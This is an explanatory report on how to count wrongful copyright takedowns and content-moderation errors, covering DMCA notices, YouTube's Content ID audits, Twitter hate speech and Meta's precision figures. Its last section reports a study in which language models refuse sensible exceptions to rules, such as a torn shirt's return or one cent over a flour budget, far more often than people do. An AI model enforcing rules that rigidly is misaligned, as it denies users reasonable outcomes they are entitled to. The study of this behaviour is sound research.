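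Both critics point out that the researchers did not measure how much piracy the notices failed to stop. Infringing copies often reappear after removal, so the rights holder has to send another notice. The composer Maria Schneider told Congress she had spent "countless hours" trying to get illegal uploads removed, mostly without success. Extra checks on every notice would slow that work, and the study does not estimate the added burden.

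### What the 28.4 percent can support

The researchers' caveats mostly suggest an undercount. In 26 percent of cases the reviewers could not examine the material, usually because it was no longer online, and they assumed the request was valid unless something else showed otherwise. Google also withheld duplicate requests and some of those it had rejected. But the reviewers did not do a full fair use analysis, so some of the uses they flagged would fail one.

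The figure is good evidence that, in 2013, more than a quarter of the requests sent to Google Search had a defect or an open question that a person could see. It supports the researchers' argument that senders should check their software more often. It does not measure the wrongful share of actions, which depends on which requests Google acted on and whether each use was lawful. It also does not measure the false positive rate, because nobody counted the lawful pages that the senders' software scanned and left alone.

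For contextual exceptions, 7.3 percent is a better starting point than 28.4 percent. The true share of requests aimed at fair uses could be close to zero if nearly all the flagged remixes and covers infringed. It could also be above 7.3 percent, because some pages the reviewers never saw may have contained fair uses.

### Following parodies instead of notices

Researchers can also start with a set of uses that probably fall under an exception and see how many stay online. In a 2018 study, Erickson and Kretschmer followed 1,839 music video parodies uploaded to YouTube in 2012. Over four years, 40.8 percent disappeared.

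Erickson and Kretschmer attribute 32.9 percent of the takedowns to copyright notices, which would be about 247 videos, or 13 percent of the parodies sampled. If the 32.9 percent instead refers to the whole sample, the number is about 605. They also cite a 2018 study by Jacques and colleagues, who attributed 32.1 percent of takedowns to algorithms and 6.4 percent to manual requests, a ratio of about five to one.

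This method comes closer to measuring a false positive rate because it includes the parodies that stayed up. Copyright notices removed 13 percent of the parodies over four years, which would be the false positive rate if every parody had been lawful. But Erickson and Kretschmer say only that many of the videos should have benefited from an exception. A parody can copy more than the law allows, and rights holders may have been more likely to remove the ones that did. Calculating the rate would require a lawyer to judge whether each video, removed or not, was lawful, preferably without knowing which had been removed.

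Even so, the parody study is stronger evidence of harm to contextual exceptions than the Lumen sample. Most of the Lumen requests targeted sites people use to find pirated files, while every video in the parody study was at least a candidate for an exception. The parody result is weak evidence about takedowns in general, because parodies are a small and unusual part of what people upload.

### Five billion requests a year

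The number of requests has grown enormously since these studies. Google processed about 230 million in 2013. In 2025 Google Search alone processed more than five billion, or about 14 million a day, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*, an article from a news site that covers file sharing and copyright. The requests had four outcomes:

| Outcome in 2025 | Share of requests | What happened |
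|---|---|---|
| Removed | 54% | Google dropped the link from its search results |
| Not in index | 35% | Google had not listed the page yet, and blocked it from appearing later |
| Duplicate | 8% | Someone had already reported the same address |
| No action | 3% | Google found a problem with the request |

Google removed only about half of the reported links but refused very few requests. Many of the other links were "not in index", partly because the senders' software finds or predicts new addresses for pirate sites before Google lists them. Google blocks those pages before any search user could have seen the link.

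The 3 percent amounts to roughly 150 million requests. Some senders ask Google to remove Wikipedia entries, *New York Times* articles, dictionaries and government websites. TorrentFreak reports that Google usually catches these errors when the site has a certain audience and reputation. Google might be less likely to catch an error involving the film critic's personal website, and if it wrongly removed the site, the removal would appear in the table as a success.

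One agent, Link-Busters, sent more than 3.2 billion of the requests, mostly for book publishers. It mainly targets shadow libraries, sites that offer pirated books and articles, and TorrentFreak considers its record good. A sender this large can lower the average refusal rate enough to hide problems with other senders. If Google had refused none of Link-Busters' requests, the 150 million refusals would be about 8 percent of the requests from all other senders. An auditor should therefore sample each major sender's requests separately and take another sample from the small senders.

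Refusal rates are also hard to compare between companies. Microsoft reports that Bing accepted 99.71 percent of the 254.7 million addresses that senders asked it to remove between January and June 2026. Its refusal rate of 0.29 percent is about a tenth of Google's. But Microsoft counts only requests that comply with its requirements, so it may have excluded some bad requests before calculating the rate. A high acceptance rate could mean that senders are careful or that the platform hardly checks.

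YouTube comes closer to measuring one kind of abuse, because its staff check removal requests for false claims of ownership. Anyone can submit a request through its public web form, but YouTube restricts access to its more powerful tools. In 2025 its reviewers judged more than 6 percent of web-form requests to be likely false claims of ownership. Google's *Transparency Report* also gives a figure of over 6 percent for the videos in web-form requests in the second half of 2023, when attempted abuse was more than ten times as common through the web form as through YouTube's other removal tools. For the first half of 2021, TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* put abusive requests at 8.6 percent and otherwise invalid ones at 6.5 percent.

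These percentages count requests that YouTube's reviewers caught and rejected. They leave out requests from impostors who convinced the reviewers and from real owners who used the form to remove a lawful parody or review.

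## Counting wrongful claims in YouTube's Content ID

Web-form requests are a tiny share of copyright enforcement on YouTube. Content ID accounted for 99.48 percent of the platform's copyright actions in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, and just 4,454 rights holders made all of its claims. YouTube's dispute figures could suggest that well under 1 percent of those claims are wrong, while an outside audit found false claims on 45 percent of one group of recordings. The figures can both be right because the first is a share of all Content ID claims and the second is a share of the recordings in that group.

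### How a recording draws a claim

Suppose a pianist records Beethoven's "Moonlight" Sonata at home and posts it on YouTube. Two copyrights can apply to recorded music, one in the composition and one in the recording. The copyright in the sonata expired long ago, and the pianist owns the copyright in this recording. A record label that has released its own version owns the copyright in that version but has no rights over the pianist's.

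The label has given YouTube its recording as a reference file. Content ID first compares the sound of the pianist's upload with the reference recordings, a step called Audio ID. If it finds no match, it compares the tune with the melodies in its database, a step called Melody ID, which can catch cover versions. A preliminary draft of the audit, *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), takes this sequence from a patent by Google employees. One upload can still receive several claims, because a label, a publisher and other companies may each have an entry in the database.

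Each entry also contains information from the rights holder, including who owns the work, in which countries, and whether YouTube should monetize, block or track matching videos. Rights holders choose to monetize more than 90 percent of claims, so a wrongful claim usually costs the uploader advertising income and leaves the video online. YouTube does not require a copyright's expiry date. Rights holders are responsible for updating their entries when a work enters the public domain, and if they forget, the claims usually continue until an uploader objects.

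A YouTube team uses software and manual review to look for reference files that may be causing false claims. If the rights holder doesn't respond to a query about a file, YouTube removes it and releases every claim based on it. A single bad file can affect thousands of videos. One news channel's file contained NASA footage of a Mars rover and led to claims against NASA.

### What the dispute figures can show

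Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51 percent, and won 67.42 percent of the disputes. That comes to about 8.66 million successful disputes, or 0.35 percent of all claims.

YouTube presents similar figures for the second half of 2023 as reassuring, because disputes are rare and uploaders who file them have "real recourse". The low dispute rate alone does not establish how accurate the claims are, though most may well be valid, since many uploads contain a commercial song.

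Critics see problems in the same kind of figures. Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, took the first figures YouTube published as proof that overblocking is real. EFF replied that creators lack the time and money to lobby YouTube for improvements, and can't leave in protest because they have no comparable platform to move to. If so, a low dispute rate may be due as much to creators giving up as to claims being accurate.

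The outcome of a dispute is also weak evidence of whether the claim was right. An uploader wins if the rights holder releases the claim or doesn't answer in time. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Berkowitz of 29 disputed claims, in which rights holders released 8 and let the other 21 lapse. Some lapsed claims may have been valid but not worth defending. But the rights holder also decides whether to reject a dispute, so some of the 4.2 million disputes that failed in 2025 may have been justified. Uploaders who appealed a rejection that year won 75 percent of the time, but few uploaders appeal. In the second half of 2023, they appealed 6 percent of failed disputes.

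Uploaders can also remove a claim without disputing it by editing out the music, and YouTube then counts the claim as unchallenged. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims*, describes a newer option that lets creators outside the European Economic Area replace a claimed song with an AI-generated instrumental. A creator who had paid for a license might still prefer a quick swap to a dispute.

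Dispute rates partly reflect what the uploader stands to lose. In 2025 uploaders contested 9.9 percent of web-form removals, about nineteen times the rate for Content ID claims. False ownership claims are more common through the web form, but a removal also takes the whole video down, so the uploader has more reason to object. Dispute rates also seem to depend on how the rights holder makes the claim. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed 1.13 percent of manual claims and 0.54 percent of automated ones. People may make more mistakes than the software, or they may deal with more debatable uses.

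Estimating the wrongful share of claims from disputes requires knowing what fraction of wrongful claims end in a successful dispute. YouTube has not published that fraction. The table shows how much the estimate depends on it, assuming that every successful dispute involved a wrongful claim.

| Share of wrongful claims that uploaders dispute successfully | Wrongful claims in 2025 | Wrongful share of all claims |
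|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.7 million | 0.35% |
| 50% | 17 million | 0.7% |
| 10% | 87 million | 3.5% |
| 2% | 433 million | 17% |

The first row would be right only if every uploader who received a wrongful claim disputed it and won. We can't tell from the dispute data which of the other rows is closest to the true figure.

### Uploading music with a known copyright status

An audit can count wrongful claims by uploading music whose copyright status the researchers already know. *Out of Tune?*, a public abstract by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, reports that Content ID claimed 45 percent of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45 percent of those it should have claimed. The details come from the preliminary draft, so some of the numbers may change.

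The researchers prepared 15,740 videos, each with a blank screen and a music soundtrack, and kept them private. YouTube reports when Content ID finishes checking a video, even if it makes no claim, so the researchers could tell which videos had passed and which were still waiting. They used three samples.

| Sample | Contents | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Contemporary | 4,000 thirty-second extracts from copyrighted recordings on Spotify | A claim on every upload |
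| Old classical | 790 freely licensed recordings of public domain compositions | No claims |
| US–EU classical | Recordings of 630 compositions still in copyright in the EU, some of them in the public domain in the US | Claims in the EU, and in the US only if the composition is still in copyright there |

Content ID claimed 2,186 of the 4,000 extracts from contemporary commercial recordings and made no claim on the other 1,814 (45.4 percent). It identified the right song in 2,141 of its claims (97.9 percent). The researchers confirmed most of these matches by comparing titles and artists, and used a language model to judge the 197 unclear cases.

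The old classical sample included concerts from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, Bach played by the pianist Kimiko Ishizaka, and piano pieces that Bernd Krueger produced with notation software. The recordings have Creative Commons licenses, which let other people use them, and YouTube's rules exclude these recordings from Content ID. So every claim was an error under YouTube's policy, even if the recording was still in copyright. Content ID claimed 359 of the 790 uploads, or 45.4 percent.

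### Where the false claims came from

Those 359 uploads drew 417 claims, all of which named the wrong recording, although 386 named the right composition. For example, Content ID might identify a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as another artist's recording from 2010.

Arnórsson and colleagues describe the matching as accurate and put much of the blame on poor rights data. That explanation fits the 122 claims to a composition better than the 295 claims to a recording. A label that owns one performance of a Bach suite has a valid claim only against copies of that performance, so a match with someone else's performance of the same suite is a misidentification. Requiring expiry dates would not prevent this, because the label's own recording may still be in copyright. But the researchers could see only the titles and names attached to the reference files, so some of these cases may be correct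 matches to mislabelled files.

Classical musicians are especially likely to face this kind of error. Berkowitz (2022), in *Classical Musicians v. Copyright Bots*, explains that the software treats a close resemblance to a label's recording as an identical match, and that nearly everything these musicians play is in the public domain. Two pianists' performances of the "Moonlight" Sonata usually differ less than two pop singers' versions of the same song.

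The 122 composition claims had no basis, because nobody owned the compositions. In 78 of them, the composition title or composer entered in the database did not fit the title of the matched recording. One entry credited a work by Joseph Haydn to Béla Bartók, who died in 1945, more than a century after Haydn. A mandatory expiry date would catch honest oversights, but entries with the wrong composer would have the wrong date.

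The music professor Ulrich Kaiser posted old recordings that had entered the public domain in Germany. TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads (Updated)* describes how he opened a test account and soon received claims over music by Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner. Content ID may have recognized these recordings correctly, and storing the date their rights expired in each country might have prevented the claims.

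A company listed as LatinAutorPerf appeared in 81 of the 417 false claims in the audit, more than any other claimant. Universal's publishing arm was second, with 40. Arnórsson and colleagues conclude that LatinAutorPerf systematically claims compositions it does not own or represent, and call the pattern consistent with copyfraud, the false assertion of copyright over works that are free to use.

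The public abstract attributes the 45 percent error rate to "copyright trolls". The counts don't support that for the sample as a whole, since LatinAutorPerf appeared in only 19 percent of the false claims and the draft lists 76 other claimants. Those included Universal, Sony and Warner, probably because Content ID had confused recordings. Trolling is a better explanation for the composition claims. If all 81 of LatinAutorPerf's claims were composition claims, as its listing as a publisher suggests, it was involved in two-thirds of that group. The audit can't show whether anyone deliberately entered false information.

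### The gap between major and independent labels

Content ID also missed nearly half of the copyrighted extracts, which gives rights holders their own complaint about it. It claimed about 90 percent of the recordings from Universal, Sony, Warner and their subsidiaries, but only about 51 percent of the others. The researchers estimate that the most popular independent recordings were 67 percentage points more likely to be claimed than the least popular ones. For the major labels, the difference was 25 points.

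The researchers checked whether weak detection could explain the missing claims. Of the extracts, 54.65 percent drew a claim, and 97.9 percent of those claims named the right song, so 53.5 percent of extracts drew a correct claim. In 2007 Google engineers found that similar technology recognized about 90 percent of recordings under poor conditions and 99.7 percent of full tracks. Dividing 53.5 percent by those two rates implies that between 53.7 and 59.5 percent of recognizable extracts drew a correct claim. Even at the 90 percent detection rate, about 40 percent of the extracts that Content ID should have been able to recognize drew no correct claim.

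The main reason is probably that the database had no usable reference file for those recordings. Independent artists usually can't join Content ID directly and have to go through a distributor. DistroKid charges $4.95 a year for each single and keeps 20 percent of the Content ID revenue it collects, while CD Baby has no separate enrollment fee but keeps 30 percent. An artist whose song would earn two dollars a year from other people's videos has no reason to pay DistroKid's fee. The 45 percent of extracts without a claim therefore includes recordings by artists who were shut out, artists who decided it wasn't worthwhile, and some who may never have heard of Content ID.

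Opening Content ID to everyone would help some of these artists, but it could also lead to more false claims. LatinAutorPerf gained access despite the current restrictions. Arnórsson and colleagues suggest a compromise in which smaller rights holders could use the matching tools to find copies, but would have to pass stricter checks before they could monetize or block them. Their draft includes no estimate of what these checks would cost.

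### Copyright terms in the US and the EU

Copyright can expire at different times in different countries. All of Dmitri Shostakovich's works are protected in the EU until 2045, but in the United States the First Symphony is already in the public domain, while the Fifth is still protected. A correct claim on the First Symphony would therefore apply in the EU but not in the United States.

To test this, the researchers needed Content ID to make claims on compositions, but the software looks for a matching recording first. When an upload drew a recording claim, they removed the high frequencies, altered the pitch and uploaded it again, up to six times, hoping the software would stop recognizing the recording but still recognize the tune. The audit presumably needed 15,740 videos because of these repeated uploads.

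The final sample had 1,696 pairs of a composition and a database entry that claimed it. Of the claims on compositions still protected in the United States, 62 percent applied there, compared with 49 percent of the claims on compositions in the US public domain. Some of that gap arose because the two groups contained different composers. Among works by the same composer, the difference was only 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on how the researchers determined US copyright status. Rights holders apparently choose the countries where they claim a composer's whole catalog without checking each piece.

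The 49 percent figure measures how often composition claims covered the wrong country. The sample included only compositions that had already received such a claim, so the figure is not a false positive rate for uploads and can't show how often a public domain composition would receive one.

### Why 0.35 percent and 45 percent are compatible

The 0.35 percent is the share of all YouTube claims that were successfully disputed. The 45 percent is a false positive rate, based only on the 790 uploads that should have had no claim. Those 790 were an unusually hard test, because the database contains many performances of the same classical pieces and the differences between them can be slight.

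If people posted a million recordings like these in a year, Content ID would make about 528,000 false claims at the audit's rate of 417 claims for every 790 uploads. Those claims would be a serious problem for the musicians, but they would equal only 0.02 percent of the claims made in 2025. If none of the musicians objected, YouTube would count all 528,000 as unchallenged. The audit's rate may not apply to other classical recordings, and it should not be applied to YouTube as a whole.

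YouTube could estimate the share of wrongful claims by having independent reviewers check a random sample for the match, the ownership and the way the uploader used the work. The audit did not test fair use. The researchers uploaded music over a blank screen, with no criticism or parody, so none of the false claims they found involved a contextual exception. Their scoring would count a claim on the film critic's forty-second clip as correct, because the film is in copyright and the software identified it.

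YouTube's dispute figures do not separate disputes about fair use from those about licenses or ownership. YouTube does report how often its staff reject removal requests sent through its web form because the sender did not adequately confirm having considered copyright exceptions. They rejected 0.42 percent of requests for this reason in the second half of 2023, far fewer than they rejected as likely false claims of ownership. Neither set of figures counts videos that people decided not to make. EFF argues that Content ID makes almost any use of music risky, and that critics rarely include the parts of songs they are analyzing.

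## Counting wrongful removals in the moderation of speech

Content ID finds billions of matches a year, but violations of speech rules can be much rarer. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) estimated that, on average across eight languages, 0.29 percent of tweets on one day in September 2022 were hateful. At that base rate, even a fairly accurate filter takes down far more allowed posts than hateful ones.

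Suppose a platform runs a filter with 90 percent recall and a 2 percent false positive rate on a million posts, 2,900 of which are hateful. The filter flags 2,610 of the hateful posts and 19,942 of the others. Only about 12 percent of the flagged posts are hateful, so if the platform removed them all automatically, about 88 percent of its removals would be wrong. To reach 90 percent precision with the same recall, the filter could flag only 290 posts that aren't hateful, a false positive rate of about 0.03 percent.

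The overall rate can also hide errors on contextual exceptions. If 1,000 of the allowed posts quote hateful language to condemn it and the filter flags every one, they account for only 0.1 percentage points of the 2% overall rate. To find out how a filter treats quotation, someone has to collect posts that quote hateful language and count the errors among those alone.

### One day on Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues started with all 375 million public tweets from a single day, collected about ten minutes after posting. They sampled 540,000 tweets in eight languages and from four countries where most tweets are in English. Three native speakers labeled each tweet under Twitter's policy. They labeled a tweet hateful if it attacked a protected group, such as a religion or an ethnicity, or encouraged violence against one. They put tweets that were only insulting or profane in a separate category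 because the policy allowed them.

Five months later, the researchers found that 80 percent of the 706 hateful tweets in the random language samples were still online. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind 8.6 percent. The other 11.8 percent had been deleted individually, and Twitter's data did not show whether the company or the author had deleted them. Twitter's recall was therefore at most about 20 percent, excluding any tweets it removed in the first ten minutes.

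Twitter removed scams and adult content much more often than hate speech. After adjustment for differences between tweets and their authors, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. The difference for hate speech was close to zero. Violent hate did not disappear more often than other hate, but the sample had only 60 violent tweets, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

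Twitter changed owners during those five months. The researchers mainly hold the earlier moderation team responsible, because it stayed for about the first month and most removals probably happen early.

### Errors on quoted hate

To find out whether software could have done better, the researchers tested open-source classifiers and Perspective API, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity, and chose the best one for each language. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper that used part of the same data, found no setting at which both exceeded 50 percent.

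They also tried GPT-5.1, then a leading language model, which gave a yes-or-no answer for each tweet. Its recall was high, but its precision was very low. This is only weak evidence about what a language-model judge could do with a full policy prompt. The prompt allowed posts that were merely offensive or political but made no exception for quoting hate to condemn it, and the model saw each tweet without the surrounding conversation. The prompt's definition of hate also appears broader than the annotators', since it included "subtle or implicit negativity" toward a group, which may explain some of the apparent errors.

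To see why the classifiers made mistakes, the researchers read the allowed tweets among the top-scoring 0.5 percent. Offensive tweets that targeted no protected group made up 38 percent of the top-scoring tweets on average. Other mistakes involved tweets that quoted or mentioned hate, such as one in the earlier paper that asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Some replies could have been hateful or harmless, depending on the message they answered.

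A keyword search produced an even more lopsided result. The researchers searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases that directly called for killing a racial or religious group and that they expected to be unambiguous. Of the 90 matches, they judged only 5 to be real violent hate. A filter that removed every match as violent hate would have been wrong 94 percent of the time.

### Using software to decide what people read first

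The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at deciding which to remove. About half the hateful tweets fell in the top 3.2 percent by score. In a million tweets, that group would contain 32,000 tweets, about 1,450 of them hateful. Removing the whole group would be wrong for 95 percent of the tweets in it. But a moderator reading the group would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in every 345 in a random sample.

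In triage, software ranks posts and people decide what to remove. Tonneau and colleagues simulated this with a ranking that combined each tweet's hatefulness score with its early likes, replies and shares, so that moderators would see widely read hate first. They assumed that three people would review each tweet and that each person could read 100 tweets an hour. Under these assumptions, one full-time moderator position covers about 267 tweets a day.

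With the staffing Twitter reported in 2023, moderation would have prevented an average of 24.5 percent of exposure (early interactions with hateful tweets) across six languages. The researchers then estimated the cost of preventing 80 percent and compared it with the largest fines regulators could impose.

| Language | Annual cost of preventing 80% of exposure | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or about $66 million | 10% of global turnover under the UK Online Safety Act |
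| German | About $21 million | €50 million under the German law then in force |
| All eight languages | 7.9% of revenue, or about $400 million | 10% in the UK, 6% in the EU |

The total for all eight languages would pay for 21,665 moderator positions. If one person reviewed each tweet instead of three, the cost would fall to 2.6 percent of revenue. Finding 80 percent of all hateful tweets, including those hardly anyone reads, would cost 16.6 percent of revenue. Preventing exposure is cheaper because two-thirds of hateful tweets received no early engagement, while the 11 percent with the most early engagement received 80 percent of the total.

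These estimates depend on moderators recognizing hate correctly and acting before more people see it, but the trained annotators agreed only moderately about which tweets were hateful, offensive or neutral. The simulation also used interactions from the first ten minutes both to rank tweets and to measure the exposure prevented. A real platform that waited for that information could not prevent those interactions. The cost estimates exclude management, training and infrastructure.

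The simulation supports the researchers' argument that platforms could afford to find much more hate, but it does not estimate how many allowed tweets the moderators would remove by mistake. A moderator who sees only the text of a reply may misread a quotation, as a classifier does.

### Removing too much and too little

A platform can make both kinds of error at once. The filter in the first example wrongly flagged 19,942 posts and still missed 290 hateful ones.

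Facebook's failure in Myanmar is a severe case of under-removal. In 2017 the country's security forces used Facebook to spread commentary that dehumanized the Rohingya minority, while a campaign of killing, rape and arson drove more than 740,000 people into Bangladesh. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* quotes Facebook's later admission that it had failed to stop people using the platform to "foment division and incite offline violence". A Myanmar expert told the organization that Facebook probably had too few Burmese-speaking moderators, and that its software could not read a Burmese font. That same year, YouTube introduced software that later deleted evidence of war crimes in Syria.

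Cases like Myanmar are the main reason some people consider under-removal the greater harm. A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, but it cannot undo an attack. Tonneau and colleagues cite research linking online hate to poorer mental health and to attacks on refugees in Germany. They argue that cutting human reviewers and relying on automation does not protect free expression, because it leaves more hate online and removes more legitimate speech. They add that a platform could show hateful posts to fewer people without deleting them.

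This argument is strongest for threats and incitement, but the researchers estimated that only about 11,000 of the 225,000 hateful tweets posted each day in the eight languages were violent. Over-removal can also hurt the people that hate speech rules are meant to protect. Tonneau and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, who found that both people and software silence users who share their encounters with racism.

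### What platforms report about their mistakes

In December 2024 Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Facebook's owner, Meta, said the company too often removed or restricted harmless content (Heath, *Meta says it's mistakenly moderating too much*, 2024). The next month Meta announced changes intended to allow more speech and reduce mistakes. By August 2025 it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 percent, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Because that figure counts mistakes, Meta could have achieved part of the reduction by removing less.

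Meta now also publishes its precision, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct under its own policies. To estimate it, people label a sample of the content Meta acted against, and if two reviewers disagree about an item, a third decides, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). At the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). About 9 percent of actions on Facebook and 8 percent on Instagram were therefore wrongful.

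By another, more favorable measure, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). But people posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, so the number of wrongful removals was still large. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, gives Meta's totals as more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or over 570,000 a day. In the following quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

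An overall average can hide poor performance on particular rules. On Bluesky, annotators agreed with about 95 percent of all labels but only half of those for rudeness. Meta's 91 percent precision is little help in judging how it treats posts that quote hate. Precision also leaves out the violations that Meta missed. Between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16 percent to 0.20–0.21 percent, an increase Meta attributes to real-world events.

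The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's moderation decisions. Since the law took effect, users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and platforms have reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, dates these figures to February 2026 and puts reversals at nearly 50 million. The figures include account suspensions and limits on a post's visibility as well as removals.

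The three headline figures are shares of different totals.

| Reported figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| About 9% wrong on Facebook in mid-2026 | Content that Facebook acted against |
| Less than 0.1% wrongly removed by Meta in late 2025 | Everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram |
| 30% reversed by platforms in the EU | Moderation decisions that users appealed |

Overturn rates can be especially misleading because many wrongful removals are never appealed. In the first quarter of 2020, Facebook removed 6.3 million items as terrorist propaganda. Human Rights Watch reports that users appealed 180,100 of these and won 22,900 times, an overturn rate of 13 percent. Facebook restored another 199,200 items without an appeal, so appeals accounted for only about a tenth of the restorations. For hate speech, however, almost all the restorations followed an appeal.

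The European Commission says EU rules also require platforms to report the error rates of their automated moderation. Comparing these rates across platforms would still require knowing how each platform defines an error.

### The loss of war footage from Syria

In 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find violent and extremist videos. Syrian activists had posted footage of bombings, executions and chemical attacks as a record of the war. Such footage can look very similar to what YouTube wanted to remove, and the difference often depends on who posted it and why.

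The Syrian Archive saves copies of these videos and checks whether the originals are still online. By June 2020, 361,061 of the 1,748,358 YouTube videos in its collection, or 21 percent, were no longer available on YouTube, according to Human Rights Watch. A sister project for Yemen found that 14 percent of the YouTube videos in its collection were no longer on the site.

In March 2020, during the pandemic, YouTube started letting software remove some videos without human review. According to Jeff Deutch, a Syrian Archive researcher quoted in the Taipei Times (2020), the share of its Syrian videos that were missing had risen from 13 to 20 percent since the start of that year. The timing suggests that automation caused some of the increase, but the figures alone can't prove it.

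The 21 percent doesn't measure YouTube's errors, because some of the missing videos may have been deleted or made private by their own users, and some may have broken YouTube's rules. It also leaves out videos that disappeared before the archive could copy them and videos that YouTube removed and later restored. The restorations are stronger evidence of over-removal. By March 2021 the Syrian Archive had helped restore more than 650,000 videos, according to TRT World's *Activists accuse YouTube of destroying digital evidence of Syria war*.

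In *YouTube admits 'wrong call' over deletion of Syrian war crime videos* (Middle East Eye, 2017), YouTube said that its software only flagged videos and that trained staff made the decisions. After it began relying more on automation in 2020, YouTube acknowledged that this meant removing more videos that might not break its rules. It has also said that it sometimes makes the wrong call because of the volume of uploads, and that it acts quickly when someone points out a mistake.

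That remedy depends on someone noticing the removal and being able to challenge it. Baraa Razzouk, a student journalist in Idlib, recovered 17 videos after the Thomson Reuters Foundation contacted YouTube about the account. YouTube agreed that the removals were mistakes but noted that nobody had appealed them through its internal process. The citizen journalist Al Mutez Billah could not appeal because the Islamic State group had killed him three years before YouTube deleted his channel, which was never restored.

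Investigators may need such videos years later. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli, based largely on seven videos of killings posted on social media. Human Rights Watch agrees that platforms should promptly remove material that could incite violence, but wants an independent organization to preserve potential evidence for investigators. It cites the US system for child sexual abuse material, under which platforms take the material down, keep it for 90 days and send a copy to a national center.

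## Whether language models make exceptions when they apply rules

A language-model judge can read the film critic's commentary and the policy's exceptions, but it may still enforce a rule when doing so makes no sense. Researchers have tested this mostly with everyday rules about refunds, groceries and pets. In some experiments the models almost never made an exception, while in others they considered a rule's purpose much as people do.

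### A torn shirt and a bag of flour

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) asked people and language models what they would do as a customer service agent for a shirt company that accepts returns only if the shirt is in its original condition. In the scenario, a customer asks to return a shirt that was torn when it arrived. Among the people, 72.7 percent would process the return, generally because the customer was not to blame. The models refused in the great majority of cases. OpenAI's o1 answered that the shirt did not meet the requirements because it was not in its original condition.

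The experiment had ten scenarios, each in six versions that made the case for an exception stronger or weaker. The 303 participants, all in the United States, each saw one randomly chosen version of every scenario, so about 50 people answered each version. Their answers depended heavily on the details.

| Rule | Case | People who made an exception |
|---|---|---|
| A friend says to pay no more than $10 for flour | The flour costs $10.01 | 92.3% |
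| Stop at a red light | Someone has fainted on the sidewalk ahead | 83.3% |
| Immediate food stamps only for incomes up to $150 a month | The family earns $151 | 79.1% |
| Deliver pizza only within 10 miles | The customer lives 10.01 miles away | 59.6% |
| Deliver pizza only within 10 miles | The customer lives 25 miles away | 9.4% |

The researchers put the same yes-or-no questions to 13 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, and compared how often people and models refused the exception. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 versions, than Claude in 58, than Meta's Llama models in 55 and than Gemini in 48. The models typically rejected spending even the extra cent on flour. As the versions of the shirt scenario became easier for people to excuse, Claude's refusal rate fell and then rose again.

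Those counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because people gave mixed answers and the models mostly did not. The researchers set most of the models to a temperature of zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, so its refusal rate for any one case is close to 0 or 100 percent. A model that always approved the delivery at 10.01 miles would give the same answer as most people and still differ from their refusal rate by 40 percentage points. But this consistency does not explain why the models usually answered no, even when nine in ten people answered yes.

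### Attempts to make the models more flexible

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues first told several models to decide by one of three ethical theories: consequentialism (outcomes), deontology (duties) or virtue ethics (character). This barely helped. With virtue ethics, for example, the answers of Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 4 Scout still differed significantly from people's in every version that produced usable answers, GPT-4o's in all but two and Gemini 2.5 Flash's in all but eight.

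GPT-4o's answers about the $10.01 flour suggest why. It argued from consequentialism that overspending might upset the friend, from deontology that it had a duty to follow the instruction, and from virtue ethics that obeying showed integrity. Each theory offers some reason to do what a friend asks, but none determines how much one cent matters, so the prompt changed the argument but not the answer.

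Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only a little. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate differed from people's by an average of 45.3 points without this prompt and 40.6 points with it. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which reason before answering without being asked, were also strict.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples, made much more difference. The researchers trained GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the participants' answers, sometimes with their explanations and sometimes without.

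| Training | GPT-4o: average gap from people, in points | Gemini 2.5 Flash: average gap from people, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers from the same scenario | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations from the same scenario | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations from a different scenario | 23.6 | 15.8 |

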